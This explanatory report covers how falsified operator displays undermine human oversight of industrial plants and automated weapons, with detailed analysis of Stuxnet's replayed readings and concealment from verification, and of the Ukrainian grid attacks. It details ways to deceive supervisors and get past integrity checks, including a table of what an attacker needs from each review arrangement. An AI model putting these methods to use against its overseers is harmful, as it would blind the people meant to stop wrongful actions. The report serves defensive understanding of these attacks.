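# Falsified operator displays and human review of automated weapons, from Stuxnet onward

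## How a person supervises a machine through a screen

An operator display is the screen or panel through which a person monitors a machine they cannot observe directly. Power grids, water utilities and air defence batteries all depend on such displays because their equipment is too far away or too dangerous to watch in person. Anyone who can alter the display can therefore alter what the operator believes about the machine. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a sabotage program that security researchers found in 2010. It replayed recorded normal readings to the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant while it damaged the centrifuges.

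Armed forces use the same kind of screen for human review of automated weapons, in which a person checks a weapon's proposed or ongoing action and has the power to refuse or stop it. If an attacker can falsify what the reviewer sees, the review may follow the rules exactly and still fail to protect anyone.

### From the physical object to the person

An unstaffed pumping station can control the pressure in a water main several kilometres from the control room. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts of such a system in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, meaning computers that sense or move physical things. A sensor on the pipe turns the pressure into a number. A controller, which is an industrial computer at the station, compares the number with a target and sends a command to the pump to bring the pressure closer to it. This loop runs without a person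 and repeats at intervals of anything from milliseconds to minutes.

The controller also passes the reading over a radio link, telephone line or cable to a server in the control room. The server stores it and checks it against a range that engineers have set as acceptable. Display software then draws the stored value as a figure or a coloured bar. The operator reads the display and decides whether to send back a new target or a stop command, which travels the same route in reverse.

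Data can change at any of these steps, and the consequences depend on which. If someone tampers with the pipe itself, for example by shutting off the short branch that holds the sensor, the electronics all work correctly, but the sensor measures the pressure of the trapped water, which is unrelated to the pressure in the main. If the data changes between the sensor and the controller, or in the controller's own memory, the controller also uses the false number, and the automatic protections can fail together with the operator's view. If it changes on the network or in the server, the controller still regulates the true pressure, but the control room's operators and alarms depend on the false one. If it changes only in the display software, the server's archive may still hold the right value, and an engineer who compares the two will find the difference. An attacker could also leave the reading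 alone and widen the range within which the software raises no alarm.

Control systems commonly have duplicate servers and links, but NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. If two servers receive the same altered number, comparing them will not reveal the change. Integrity checks and independent channels address falsified data more directly. An integrity check is any test of whether displayed data are authentic, current and unaltered, such as a digital signature that the controller attaches and the control room verifies. An independent channel is a source of information that does not pass through the equipment the attacker controls, such as a telephone call to a worker who reads a mechanical gauge at the station. *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, recommends both.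 A signature protects data only from the point of signing onward, so it cannot expose a number that was already false when the controller signed it.

The chain for a weapon is similar. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army Research Laboratory, treats the command of air defences as a form of process control. An aircraft takes the place of the water main and a radar that of the pressure sensor, and the console shows the crew a symbol for each object the radar follows. Two differences make the crew's position harder than the water operator's. First, software has decided whether the object is an aircraft or a missile, friendly or hostile, before the crew sees the symbol. The software can get this wrong even when no attacker is present. Hawley and colleagues attribute an "unacceptable number" of friendly-fire engagements by the Patriot air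 defence missile system, particularly in the 2003 Iraq war, to objects the system had misclassified. Second, a missile crew cannot go and look at the aircraft, whereas a utility can send someone to the pumping station.

### Supervisory control

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person watches, approves or intervenes. Hawley and colleagues trace the concept to a problem in spaceflight. Signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it moment by moment. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the computers on board. In the general form of his scheme, the operator deals with one computer, which presents information and accepts instructions, and that computer directs a second one, which runs the process. In normal operation the operator has no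 contact with the second computer.

Sheridan gave the supervisor five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. A false display misleads the operator during monitoring, so they see no reason to intervene. They also learn something false about how the machine behaves, which may distort their judgement of later episodes.

Supervision of this kind is unreliable even when the display is accurate. Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which highly motivated operators struggled to watch an uneventful source effectively for more than about half an hour. They also describe automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's decisions that makes people less attentive to contrary information. Replayed normal readings are a very uneventful source. Designers sometimes require operators to keep a log to hold their attention, but people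 can write down figures without thinking about them, and a log copied from a false screen contains the same false figures.

### Three arrangements for weapons

Armed forces divide the work between person and weapon in three main ways, which journalists and officials often describe as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These labels are loose, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on the subject, offers a usable set of definitions to start from.

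In the first arrangement, a person approves each engagement. The directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because, once active, it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot. The operator may select a group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type, such as every tank of a given model. Some homing missiles that find their target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. An operator may therefore approve an engagement after one look at a screen, some time before the weapon arrives.

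In the second, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive's term for this is "operator-supervised", and the person must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Department of Defense requires a senior review for autonomous weapons but exempts some operator-supervised ones, including systems that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. The supervisor has the least time to check anything besides the screen during such attacks.

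In the third, a person sets limits on area, duration and kind of target beforehand, and the weapon then operates without supervision. The directive requires every weapon it covers to keep engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and to break off or seek further input if it cannot. With no supervisor, human control depends mostly on these limits.

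Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, helps distinguish these arrangements. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to object, then proceeds. From level seven upward, it acts first and reports afterwards, only on request, or not at all. The operator's silence therefore blocks the action at level five, allows it at level six, and has no effect on it from level seven upward. An attacker who wants the computer to act must obtain the operator's approval at level five but only needs to prevent an objection at level six.

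| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What an attacker seeking a wrongful strike needs from the display |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each engagement | The weapon holds fire | A wrong target that looks right, so that the person acts |
| A person watches and can stop the weapon | The weapon fires | A wrong engagement that looks normal, so that the person stays passive |
| A person sets limits beforehand | The weapon operates within the limits | A false picture before activation, while the person chooses area, time and targets |

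A replay of normal readings works best when the machine acts unless a person stops it, because the attacker only has to avoid arousing suspicion. If the attacker instead wants to prevent a strike, and a person must approve each one, a screen that shows an empty sky is enough to keep a defensive battery from firing. When the battery fires unless a person stops it, the attacker would have to provoke that person into stopping a justified engagement.

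Some weapons can be operated under more than one arrangement. Patriot crews can switch from a semi-automatic to an automatic mode to engage ballistic missiles, and they used and monitored the automatic mode for this in both Gulf wars. Policy is shifting too. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026 carried by NDTV, describes revised American targeting doctrine that envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a move from the first row of the table towards the second.

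A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That phrase is less precise than it sounds. Before the 2023 revision of the department's policy, CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" had never appeared in it, and the 2023 text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording may have changed again, since a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

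### Four conditions that look alike from a distance

Reports of trouble with screens often mix up four conditions that need different remedies.

A lost display shows the person nothing, or only out-of-date information. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) gives the example of Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer that had to switch some production to manual operation after a LockerGoga malware infection. MITRE's *Denial of View* covers temporary losses, in which the display returns once the interference ends. The person can usually tell that something is missing, and can stop or switch to another method, as Norsk Hydro did. But if the screen freezes on its last good values, an inattentive operator may think it is live.

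A deceived sensor correctly reports a misleading signal. If an enemy puts an inflatable tank in a field, a drone's camera transmits an accurate image of something that looks like a tank. The data will pass every authenticity test because nobody has altered it. A different kind of sensor may help, such as one that detects engine heat.

A falsified display shows data that someone altered between the sensor and the viewer. In the pumping station, an attacker might record a quiet day's pressure readings and feed them to the control room while the real pressure climbs. Substituting recorded readings for current ones is called a replay attack. The false readings hide the problem, and according to MITRE's entry on the technique, operators who trust them may also send commands that cause the damage themselves. A comparable falsification of a weapon's display could lead the reviewer to order a wrongful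 strike.

The fourth condition is a truthful display that is badly designed. For example, a console might mark friendly and hostile aircraft with symbols that differ only by a thin line, and a tired operator might misread them. Better symbols and training address this problem but do not protect against falsified data. A well-designed screen may even make false data more persuasive, because the operator understands them at once.

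The Department of Defense makes similar distinctions in its definition of a weapon failure, which lists degraded communications, spoofing and decoys, cyber-attacks, and faulty interaction between human and machine as separate causes. This report focuses on the falsified display and uses the other three conditions as comparisons. A deceived sensor or a poor design is easy to confuse with a falsified display in practice, because in all three cases the screen appears to the operator to be working.

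### How a falsified display differs from a hard judgement

Discussions of human review tend to focus on the reviewer's judgement. Suppose a reviewer watches a truck near a military depot and has to decide whether it carries ammunition or food. The image is poor and the signs conflict, so the reviewer may get it wrong. But nobody has arranged the signs to produce a particular answer, and a longer look, better training, a colleague's opinion or a rule to refuse when in doubt would improve the odds.

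If an attacker replaces the video with footage from another day, in which soldiers load a similar truck with shells, the image is sharp and the signs agree. Even a careful reviewer approves the strike, and a colleague who sees the same footage concurs. The rule about doubt doesn't apply, because neither of them has any. The reviewer has reasoned well from evidence that the attacker chose, and more careful reasoning wouldn't change the decision, because the screen looks the same as it would if the footage were live.

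The attacker still has to keep the false picture consistent with everything else the reviewer can consult as events develop. A radio call to a patroller who can see the truck would be enough to expose the deception. Whether review works under such an attack therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewer can make such a call and has the time and a reason to do so.

### Where evidence can come from

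No investigator appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which a falsified display led to a wrongful strike by an automated weapon. This is weak reassurance, because a successful deception might be mistaken for an ordinary error and armed forces keep many of their inquiries secret. Any assessment of the risk has to draw on several kinds of indirect evidence.

Forensic analysis of malicious code comes closest to showing that the attack is feasible. Analysts can establish which readings a program replaced and where in the chain it replaced them, but they cannot tell from the code alone what the operators noticed or believed. Reports of other incidents describe real people facing false or seized screens, but mostly in civilian industry, where operators often have minutes or hours to respond and are not asked to authorize firing. Official weapon tests involve the right machines and trained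 crews, but governments publish only part of the results, and a test that disrupts a system does not necessarily falsify what its operator sees.

Mathematical work on detection can prove that a given check will miss certain falsifications, or that it must catch them, provided that the assumptions about the process and the attacker's knowledge hold. Experiments test the human operator, whom these proofs leave out, but usually in a simulator and at stakes far below those of a lethal decision. Trials of integrity checks measure how often a defence catches the attacks the researchers thought to try, and how often it wrongly flags normal data. False alarms matter because people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Military rules show what governments require of the reviewer's display, but outsiders can seldom check whether the equipment in service meets those requirements.

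## What the analysis of Stuxnet's code shows about the operators' screens

Stuxnet is the best-documented program that falsified the readings of an industrial plant. Almost all of the documentation comes from people who reverse-engineered the code without access to the control room or its staff.

Stuxnet had two main forms, which attacked different parts of the plant. An early version raised the gas pressure inside Iran's uranium centrifuges, and later versions changed their speed. The well-known replay of recorded readings comes from the pressure attack. Popular accounts describe it as part of both attacks, which makes the deception look more uniform than the evidence supports.

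### How the program came to light

According to Zetter (2011), a journalist writing in *Wired*, the discovery of Stuxnet began on June 17, 2010. Sergey Ulasen, who headed an antivirus team at VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, read an emailed report about a customer's computer in Iran that kept shutting down and restarting. Kushner, in *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, tells the same story and adds that the program carried a forged digital certificate that made it look like the product of a reliable company. The forgery caught the attention of other antivirus firms. Both accounts trace the discovery to a faulty Windows computer, not to anyone at the plant who doubted a reading.

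*W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by the American security company Symantec, was the most detailed early analysis. Its fourth revision appeared in February 2011. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Stuxnet spread mainly through USB sticks, local networks and infected engineering files, but it sabotaged only controllers whose surrounding equipment matched a narrow description.

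Researchers took longer to identify the pressure attack. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), a Symantec report, describes an older version of the code that someone had submitted to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. No antivirus company understood the sample at the time. Langner, a control-system specialist, explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) what both attacks would have done to the plant. He doubts that anyone would have found the older version without the later ones to compare it with. The older version contained the more thorough deception.

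### The cascade and its protection system

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The rotation pushes the molecules with the heavier form of uranium towards the wall, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in the lighter form that reactors and weapons need. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect many of them into a cascade. At Natanz, Iran's enrichment plant, each cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 groups called stages. Gas entered at stage 10, and from there enriched gas moved towards one end of the cascade and depleted gas towards the other.

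The inside of a centrifuge has to stay close to a vacuum. According to Langner, a slight rise in pressure makes enrichment less efficient, and a moderate one puts more strain on the spinning rotor. At about 100 millibars, a tenth of normal air pressure, the gas turns solid at room temperature.

Iran used an old European centrifuge design that, in Langner's judgement, it never managed to run reliably. It could build replacements faster than the machines broke, so it needed a plant that would keep working while individual centrifuges failed, and the cascade protection system made this possible. Each centrifuge had three fast-closing valves. If sensors detected that a machine was vibrating, the system closed its valves to isolate it, and a technician could replace it while the rest kept running. Losing several machines in one stage raised the pressure on those that remained, so each stage also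 had an exhaust valve. When the pressure passed a set limit, a small dedicated pressure controller opened this valve to release gas until the pressure fell.

Langner used official photographs and Iranian television footage to work out what the operators' monitoring screen looked like. It showed one cascade at a time, with a green dot for each running centrifuge and a grey dot for each isolated one. It also showed the pressure in each stage in millibars, and a second set of figures that was probably the difference between the actual pressure and the target. These figures reached the screen through the main controller, a Siemens model that handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades. Anyone who took over that controller could therefore decide what the screen showed.

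### The pressure attack

Stuxnet 0.5 inserted its own code between the plant's control program and the signals from the sensors and to the valves. At first the code passed all signals through unchanged, and the plant behaved normally.

McDonald and colleagues list the conditions that had to hold before Stuxnet's code did anything else. The valves that regulate flow into and out of the stages must not have changed position across 300 consecutive snapshots. Most pressure readings had to be within an expected range. At least one cascade must have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297 days. Between three and seven of the flow valves must have opened in the previous two days. Meeting these conditions could take about 30 days.

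The code then recorded the controller's input values once a second, 21 times. For the rest of the attack, it fed these values to the plant's control program in a loop, and the control room's screens showed the same values.

Meanwhile the code closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of up to six cascades. It shut off every centrifuge in the outermost stages but none in the stage where the gas entered, so the gas could no longer leave and the pressure rose. This continued until a sensor near the entry point read more than five times the expected value or a time limit expired, which took about two hours at most. The code then opened most of the flow valves and kept up the false readings for roughly another ten minutes. For most of that time, it also blocked any attempt to change the equipment's settings. It then returned to waiting.

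The plant's own program ran throughout the attack. It compared the incoming readings with its limits and detected nothing wrong, because they were genuine readings from when the plant was healthy. Any commands it issued had no effect. The automatic alarms relied on the same inputs as the operators, so they could not correct the operators' mistake.

The pressure controllers posed a harder problem for the attackers. These separate devices had their own sensors and would have opened the exhaust valves whatever the main controller had recorded. But the main controller could change their settings over a data link, so they were less independent than they looked. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code changed their calibration, the setting that translates a sensor's electrical signal into a pressure, so that they would treat any pressure as normal. The attackers needed to do the same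 to six further sensors, some of which would otherwise have cut off the gas supply and raised an alarm. The pressure controllers also had small displays. If Langner is right about the calibration, a technician who read the pressure on the device itself would presumably have seen a normal figure there too.

The analysts did not test whether a person could have noticed the loop, which repeated a 21-second recording about 350 times over two hours. The answer depends on how much the genuine figures flickered. If they were steady to the last displayed digit, the loop would have looked the same as a quiet plant. If they flickered, the same sequence repeated almost three times a minute, but the screen showed pressures as numbers, where a modern one would probably draw a curve, and a repeating pattern is much harder to see in numbers. Software could have found the loop more easily by searching the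 stored readings for exact repeats, and a later section covers the mathematics of such searches. The absence of events would not have given the attack away either, because the valves opened only three to seven times in two days, or once every seven to sixteen hours, so two uneventful hours were ordinary.

An operator might have learned more by issuing a command than by watching the screen. The recording included the valve positions, and the code discarded commands, so if someone had ordered the system to isolate a healthy centrifuge during those two hours, its dot on the screen should have stayed green. This is an inference from the analysts' description of the code, and none of them reports that anyone tried it.

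Analyses of Stuxnet's code support a 30-day wait and a 21-second recording, but many retellings say that it recorded normal operation for 30 days and played this back. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the record of a July 2025 hearing, contains written testimony making the same claim by Zetter, who also wrote a book on Stuxnet. The difference matters to anyone who designs a check, because a month of data would contain slow drifts, valve movements and machine failures, and an attacker could pick a stretch to suit the moment. Twenty-one seconds contain almost none of this, so the false picture was convincing only as long as nothing was supposed to change.

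Nobody has shown publicly whether the pressure attack broke any centrifuges. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear and suggest that the attackers changed methods because it had not fully met their goals. They point out that at five times normal pressure the gas could turn solid and do serious damage. Langner thinks the attackers took care to avoid this, because wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause. In his view, the code monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges so that it could stop in time and wear the rotors out gradually. If so, the attackers limited the damage to keep the operators from discovering that their screens were false.

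### The speed attack and the dispute about replay

The versions that spread in 2009 and 2010 attacked a smaller Siemens controller and did not interfere with the valves. This controller set the speed of the motors in one cascade through frequency converters, which control a motor's speed by setting the frequency of its electricity supply.

The centrifuges normally turned at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. In one run the code raised this to 84,600 for 15 minutes, including acceleration time. In the next run, about 27 days later, it ordered them down to 120, almost a standstill, and then back up, which took 50 minutes. The higher speed pressed the gas harder against the rotor walls. Slowing down and restarting took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and may crack. Langner suspects that the first run left most of the machines intact, since the code then switched to a different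 tactic.

The analysts disagree about what a screen that displayed motor speed would have shown in those minutes.

Symantec writes that Stuxnet stored the earlier frequencies and, during the sabotage, played them back to WinCC, the Siemens monitoring software. By this account, Stuxnet falsified the data on a Windows computer, inside its own replacement for the software library that carried data between the computer and the controller.

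Langner found that Stuxnet recorded and looped sensor inputs only in the pressure attack. He calls the belief that it also did so in the speed attack the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, and adds that the method would not have worked on the smaller controller used in the speed attack. There, he writes, the code suspended the plant's normal program, which copied the current speeds from the frequency converters into the controller's memory for monitoring software to read. The memory therefore kept the last values from before the attack. Because the rotors normally spin at a constant speed, these frozen values would have looked the same as healthy ones.

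These claims concern different places in the chain, so both could be true. Langner's has better support. Symantec also found that the code halted the normal program during the speed changes, which would have frozen the readings if that program was what refreshed them. Symantec describes the playback in only a few sentences, at the end of a list of intercepted functions, some of which it calls still obscure. The later report by McDonald and colleagues gives Symantec's claim some support. It shows that later versions of Stuxnet intercepted functions for reading individual values from the controller, while Stuxnet 0.5 did not. The later versions therefore had a means of altering readings on the Windows computer, a possibility Langner does not discuss. But the report's comparison of versions does not establish that the code used these functions to fake the speeds.

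A speed display fed through the infected equipment would probably have shown a normal, unchanging number, most likely because nothing was updating it. The Windows computer may also have supplied stored values. Which explanation is right affects what would have exposed the deception. For example, the plant's program could have increased a counter every second, and the monitoring software could have raised an alarm whenever the counter stopped. Suspending the program would have frozen the counter and triggered the alarm. But if the Windows computer was supplying false values, the attackers could have forged the counter too.

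Replay belonged to the pressure attack but was understandably attributed to the speed attack. Symantec described the 21-second recording in 2011 as part of an unfinished routine that never ran, and Langner publicised record-and-playback in a TED talk. At that time analysts had only the later versions of Stuxnet, in which the speed attack worked and the pressure attack's code was present but disabled. Zetter still conflated the two attacks in her 2025 testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, describing both versions as feeding recorded data to the monitoring stations.

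| | Pressure attack (Stuxnet 0.5) | Speed attack (2009 and 2010 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a run | About 30 days | About 13 days at first, then about 27 |
| Longest run | A little over two hours | 50 minutes |
| Plant's own control program | Ran on false inputs | Suspended |
| Readings available to screens | A 21-second recording in a loop | The last normal speed, frozen (Langner) or played back (Symantec) |
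| Cascade protection system | Deceived | Left working |

Langner notes that the attackers could easily have disabled the protection system during the speed attack, since they already had the code for it. Because they left it running, a centrifuge that cracked would have shaken, the system would have isolated it, and its dot on the operators' screens would have turned grey. The operators would have seen the losses accurately, but the speed shown to them would have been false or frozen.

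Symantec also found that Stuxnet blocked a watchdog routine on the smaller controller during the speed changes. The routine runs every tenth of a second and handles urgent conditions. If it was responsible for emergency shutdown, as Symantec assumes, operators who realised that something was wrong could not have stopped the machines safely. Human review of a weapon likewise depends on both a true picture and a working stop command. A reviewer who recognises that a display is false may still be unable to stop the weapon if the order has to pass through equipment that the attacker controls.

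### The check that went through an infected computer

To check a suspect controller, an engineer would normally read its program back and compare it with the version on file. At Natanz this meant connecting a Windows computer running Siemens' programming software, which communicated with the controller through the library that Stuxnet had replaced.

Symantec found that when an engineer requested a part of the program that Stuxnet had infected, the false library returned a copy with the malicious code removed. When the engineer requested a list of everything stored on the controller, the library left out Stuxnet's own additions. It returned an error message if the engineer requested one of those additions directly. The comparison with the file copy would therefore have shown a perfect match. Loading a fresh version of the main program did not remove the infection, because the library infected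 the new version on its way to the controller.

The engineer's screen was in effect another falsified display. The readback could reliably show whether the controller had been altered only if the computer doing the test had not been altered too. Symantec notes that the infection was easy to recognise when the controller was read through a computer that Stuxnet had not reached. A second computer from the same workshop might also have been infected, since Stuxnet was built to spread between such machines. Langner mentions a simpler test, searching the engineering computer for one telltale file name, but this works only after someone has learned the name.

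The same problem would arise with a weapon. A crew that doubted its console might ask a technician to compare the installed software with the approved version. An attacker who could gain access to the technician's laptop could make the two versions appear to match, so the laptop would need at least as much protection as the console.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a program about as old as Stuxnet that defeated another kind of check. Its Windows component was built in July 2005, and McDonald and colleagues date the earliest sign of Stuxnet's development to November of that year. The component altered programs for high-precision calculation as the computer read them from disk. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026), SentinelOne's researchers think the attackers combined this tampering with self-spreading code so that computers across a whole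 facility would produce the same wrong answers. An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer would have got the same wrong answer, and might well have trusted it more.

The tampering was also selective. Cybersecurity Help's *Fast16 malware targets nuclear explosion simulations* summarises a follow-up analysis, which found that fast16 interfered with simulations of high explosives only when the density of the simulated material exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's density is normally about 19 and exceeds 30 only under extreme compression of the kind that occurs in a nuclear weapon. Ordinary calculations came out right, so testing the software on a familiar problem would not have exposed the tampering. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) describes Iran's use of one of the affected programs as plausible, but this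 is an inference from timing and from Iranian scientists' public references to the software. Fast16 altered simulations, not readings from a live machine, so it did not falsify an operator display in the sense used here. It is relevant because its makers, like Stuxnet's, planned for a person who would double-check.

### What the false readings did not cover

Stuxnet altered data in certain controllers and computers, and the plant produced a good deal of evidence that passed through none of them.

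Sound was the most immediate sign of the attack that did not depend on the operators' screens. Slowing 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a stop, and then speeding them up again, would have been audible in the hall while the attack was under way. The code also synchronised the attack across controllers connected to the same Windows system, so several cascades could have changed pitch together. Langner believes that experienced staff could have recognised the attack by ear if they had taken off their protective headsets.

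Later evidence came from the replacement of broken centrifuges, which had to be carried out of the hall. Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet*, quoting Zetter's *Wired* article, describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, reviewed footage after a visit in January 2010. Cameras outside the cascade rooms showed workers replacing centrifuges at a startling rate. The inspectors had no reason to suspect software sabotage, but Stuxnet could not change anything their count relied on. McDonald and colleagues used another outside measure, the plant's material accounts. They compared the amounts of uranium entering and leaving the plant with the dates of Stuxnet's development, and found dips as well as periods in which the plant got less enriched uranium from the same amount of feed, or from more. These drops coincided with Stuxnet's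 development, but an unreliable plant could have had them without sabotage.

Engineers could also have found traces in the control system. The speed attack suspended the plant's program for up to an hour, which Langner thinks specialists would sooner or later have noticed with ordinary diagnostic tools. An infected WinCC computer regularly requested data from the controllers that only Stuxnet had put there. Langner measured one request every five seconds in a laboratory and considers this traffic unmistakable. Symantec gives an interval of five minutes for a similar exchange, which would have made the traffic much easier to overlook. Langner's direct capture is the better evidence, although the two may have looked at different exchanges.

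Staff needed a reason to look for this evidence, and centrifuges broke so often at Natanz that almost everything had an innocent explanation. Langner points to an official press photograph from a 2008 visit by Iran's president, in which the monitoring screen shows two isolated centrifuges. He remarks that no Western plant manager would have released such a picture. Iran also kept spare centrifuges equal to at least half the number in operation, so staff could replace failed machines without investigating why they broke.

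In most stages, the pressure attack isolated centrifuges at random, which Zetter interprets as a way to keep engineers from seeing a pattern. The speed attack alternated between two ways of damaging rotors, which made the wreckage harder to interpret. Langner estimates that hiding the attack accounted for well over half of Stuxnet's development cost.

Frequent ordinary failures help hide a deception even when its effects are visible, because people attribute the damage to a familiar cause. Error-prone military systems could offer similar cover. An investigator who found that Patriot had misclassified one more aircraft in 2003 would have had little reason to suspect a forged track. Reviewers of weapons also have less time to gather evidence. Camera footage and production accounts can reveal a slow campaign against centrifuges over months, but a reviewer judging a strike needs evidence as immediate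 as the noise in the centrifuge hall, before the weapon arrives.

### What the analyses leave open

None of these analyses contains testimony from the operators at Natanz. Langner writes that the campaign drove Iranian engineers to distraction and made them doubt their competence, but he infers this from the design of the attack and the slow progress of the programme, and cites no engineer who said so. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told him that the team had run no tests of its own in 2010 and had followed the foreign analysts' findings with interest. An Iranian account of what the operators believed may exist, but this literature does not include one.

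It is also uncertain which screens the operators had. The pressure attack is the clearer case, because footage shows control-room software that displayed the pressures and the state of each centrifuge. However, some of the best pictures come from the smaller pilot plant above ground, and the software changed over the years. Langner noticed that later footage showed dividing lines between the stages, like those he had drawn on a screenshot he published in 2011. For the speed attack, he found no WinCC screen in any picture of the control rooms, though there may have been one elsewhere, for example on a panel inside the cascade hall. If no screen displayed the rotor speeds, the staff missed the speed changes for that reason, and the argument between Langner and Symantec concerns a reading that no operator saw.

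The evidence for estimates of the damage is also weak. The chairman at the 2025 hearing repeated the usual figure, that Stuxnet reportedly destroyed 1,000 centrifuges. That would be about a quarter of the four thousand or so that Langner says Iran was operating in the summer of 2010. Langner considers it beyond dispute that Stuxnet failed to destroy a substantial number, and thinks the attackers never intended to. He estimates that the campaign set the Iranian programme back by about two years, mostly through wear and confusion. He also warns that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems visible in inspectors' reports for 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. Counts of replaced centrifuges cannot settle how much damage Stuxnet did, because they include machines that would have failed anyway.

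Even an exact figure for the damage would reveal little about the effect of the false readings on the operators' screens. Fifteen minutes at 84,600 revolutions per minute strains a centrifuge rotor whatever the screens show. The false readings mattered only if someone would otherwise have noticed the problem and stopped the machines, and the code contains no evidence of whether anyone would have.

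## Other incidents in which operators saw false or seized screens

Later attacks on electricity companies, water utilities and a petrochemical plant left better records of the people involved than Stuxnet did. Investigators interviewed some of them, and a few talked to journalists.

MITRE's catalogue sorts attacks on an operator's view into loss, denial (a temporary loss) and manipulation, which covers falsified displays. None of these categories describes a seized screen, which shows a true picture while someone else works the controls. In 2015, attackers seized Ukrainian operators' screens, and the operators lost their view soon afterwards.

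### Ukrainian control rooms, December 2015

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, workers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine watched intruders move the cursors on their screens and shut down substations. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the intruders also logged the workers out and changed their passwords. About 225,000 customers lost power.

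The operators knew at once that something was wrong because the intruders did not try to hide. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributes the outages to several people who operated the circuit breakers with ordinary remote-access software and, the companies believed, stolen passwords. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, and the security training institute SANS, adds that none of the malware on the companies' computers could have caused the blackout. The intruders opened the breakers through the companies' own control software.

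The intruders then ran a program called KillDisk, which wiped workstations and servers, and the operators' screens failed. They also corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not have closed a breaker even from a repaired workstation. At 6 p.m. one control centre lost its backup power, which the intruders had tampered with, and its staff could no longer see their network. E-ISAC and SANS conclude that this loss of view delayed the recovery but did not cause the outage.

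The companies switched to manual operation, and power returned within six hours in most places. According to Sobczak and Behr, the worst-hit companies stayed in manual mode for months because they did not trust their networks enough to go back to normal.

The intruders also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. This blocked customers' reports of the blackout, an independent source of information that operators might have needed because it did not pass through the control system. Investigators first thought the flood was meant to hide the extent of the outage from the operators, but E-ISAC and SANS later judged it more likely that the intruders wanted to frustrate customers.

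People's experiences are better documented than the technical data. An American team interviewed staff at six organisations for CISA's account but could not independently review the technical evidence. E-ISAC and SANS gave the reports their highest credibility rating, but noted that no network traffic recordings or substation equipment logs were available. Without these, nobody can rule out that some readings were also false.

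The episode suggests that an attacker could defeat human review of a weapon without deceiving the reviewer. The weapon receives the reviewer's approval as a message from a console, and anyone who controls the console can send that message. E-ISAC and SANS propose making the software ask for confirmation and limiting each workstation to part of the network. They expect an attacker who encounters these measures to bypass the workstation and send commands directly, so the equipment also has to verify where a command came from.

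### Attacks on protective equipment in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia

In December 2016 attackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The lost supply equalled a fifth of the capital's power capacity, according to a *Wired* article quoted in OODA Loop's *Crash Override Malware Took Down Ukraine’s Power Grid Last December*. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) identifies it as the first grid attack in which malware caused the disruption with little human direction.

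The program, which analysts call Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, appears in all three of MITRE's categories. One component overwrote files and left computers unusable, which is a loss of view. Another could temporarily block the connections to equipment, which Y-Security's *T0815 Denial of View* (2020), a copy of MITRE's entry, lists as a denial of view. A third could send a status code meaning that a measured value was outside its limits. MITRE files this under manipulation of view because it could mislead operators about the state of the protective relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a dangerous current.

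This false code is a much cruder deception than Stuxnet's replay of normal readings, because it indicates trouble and so gives the operator a reason to investigate. MITRE's entry describes what the program could do but does not record whether any operator in Kyiv saw the code or acted on it.

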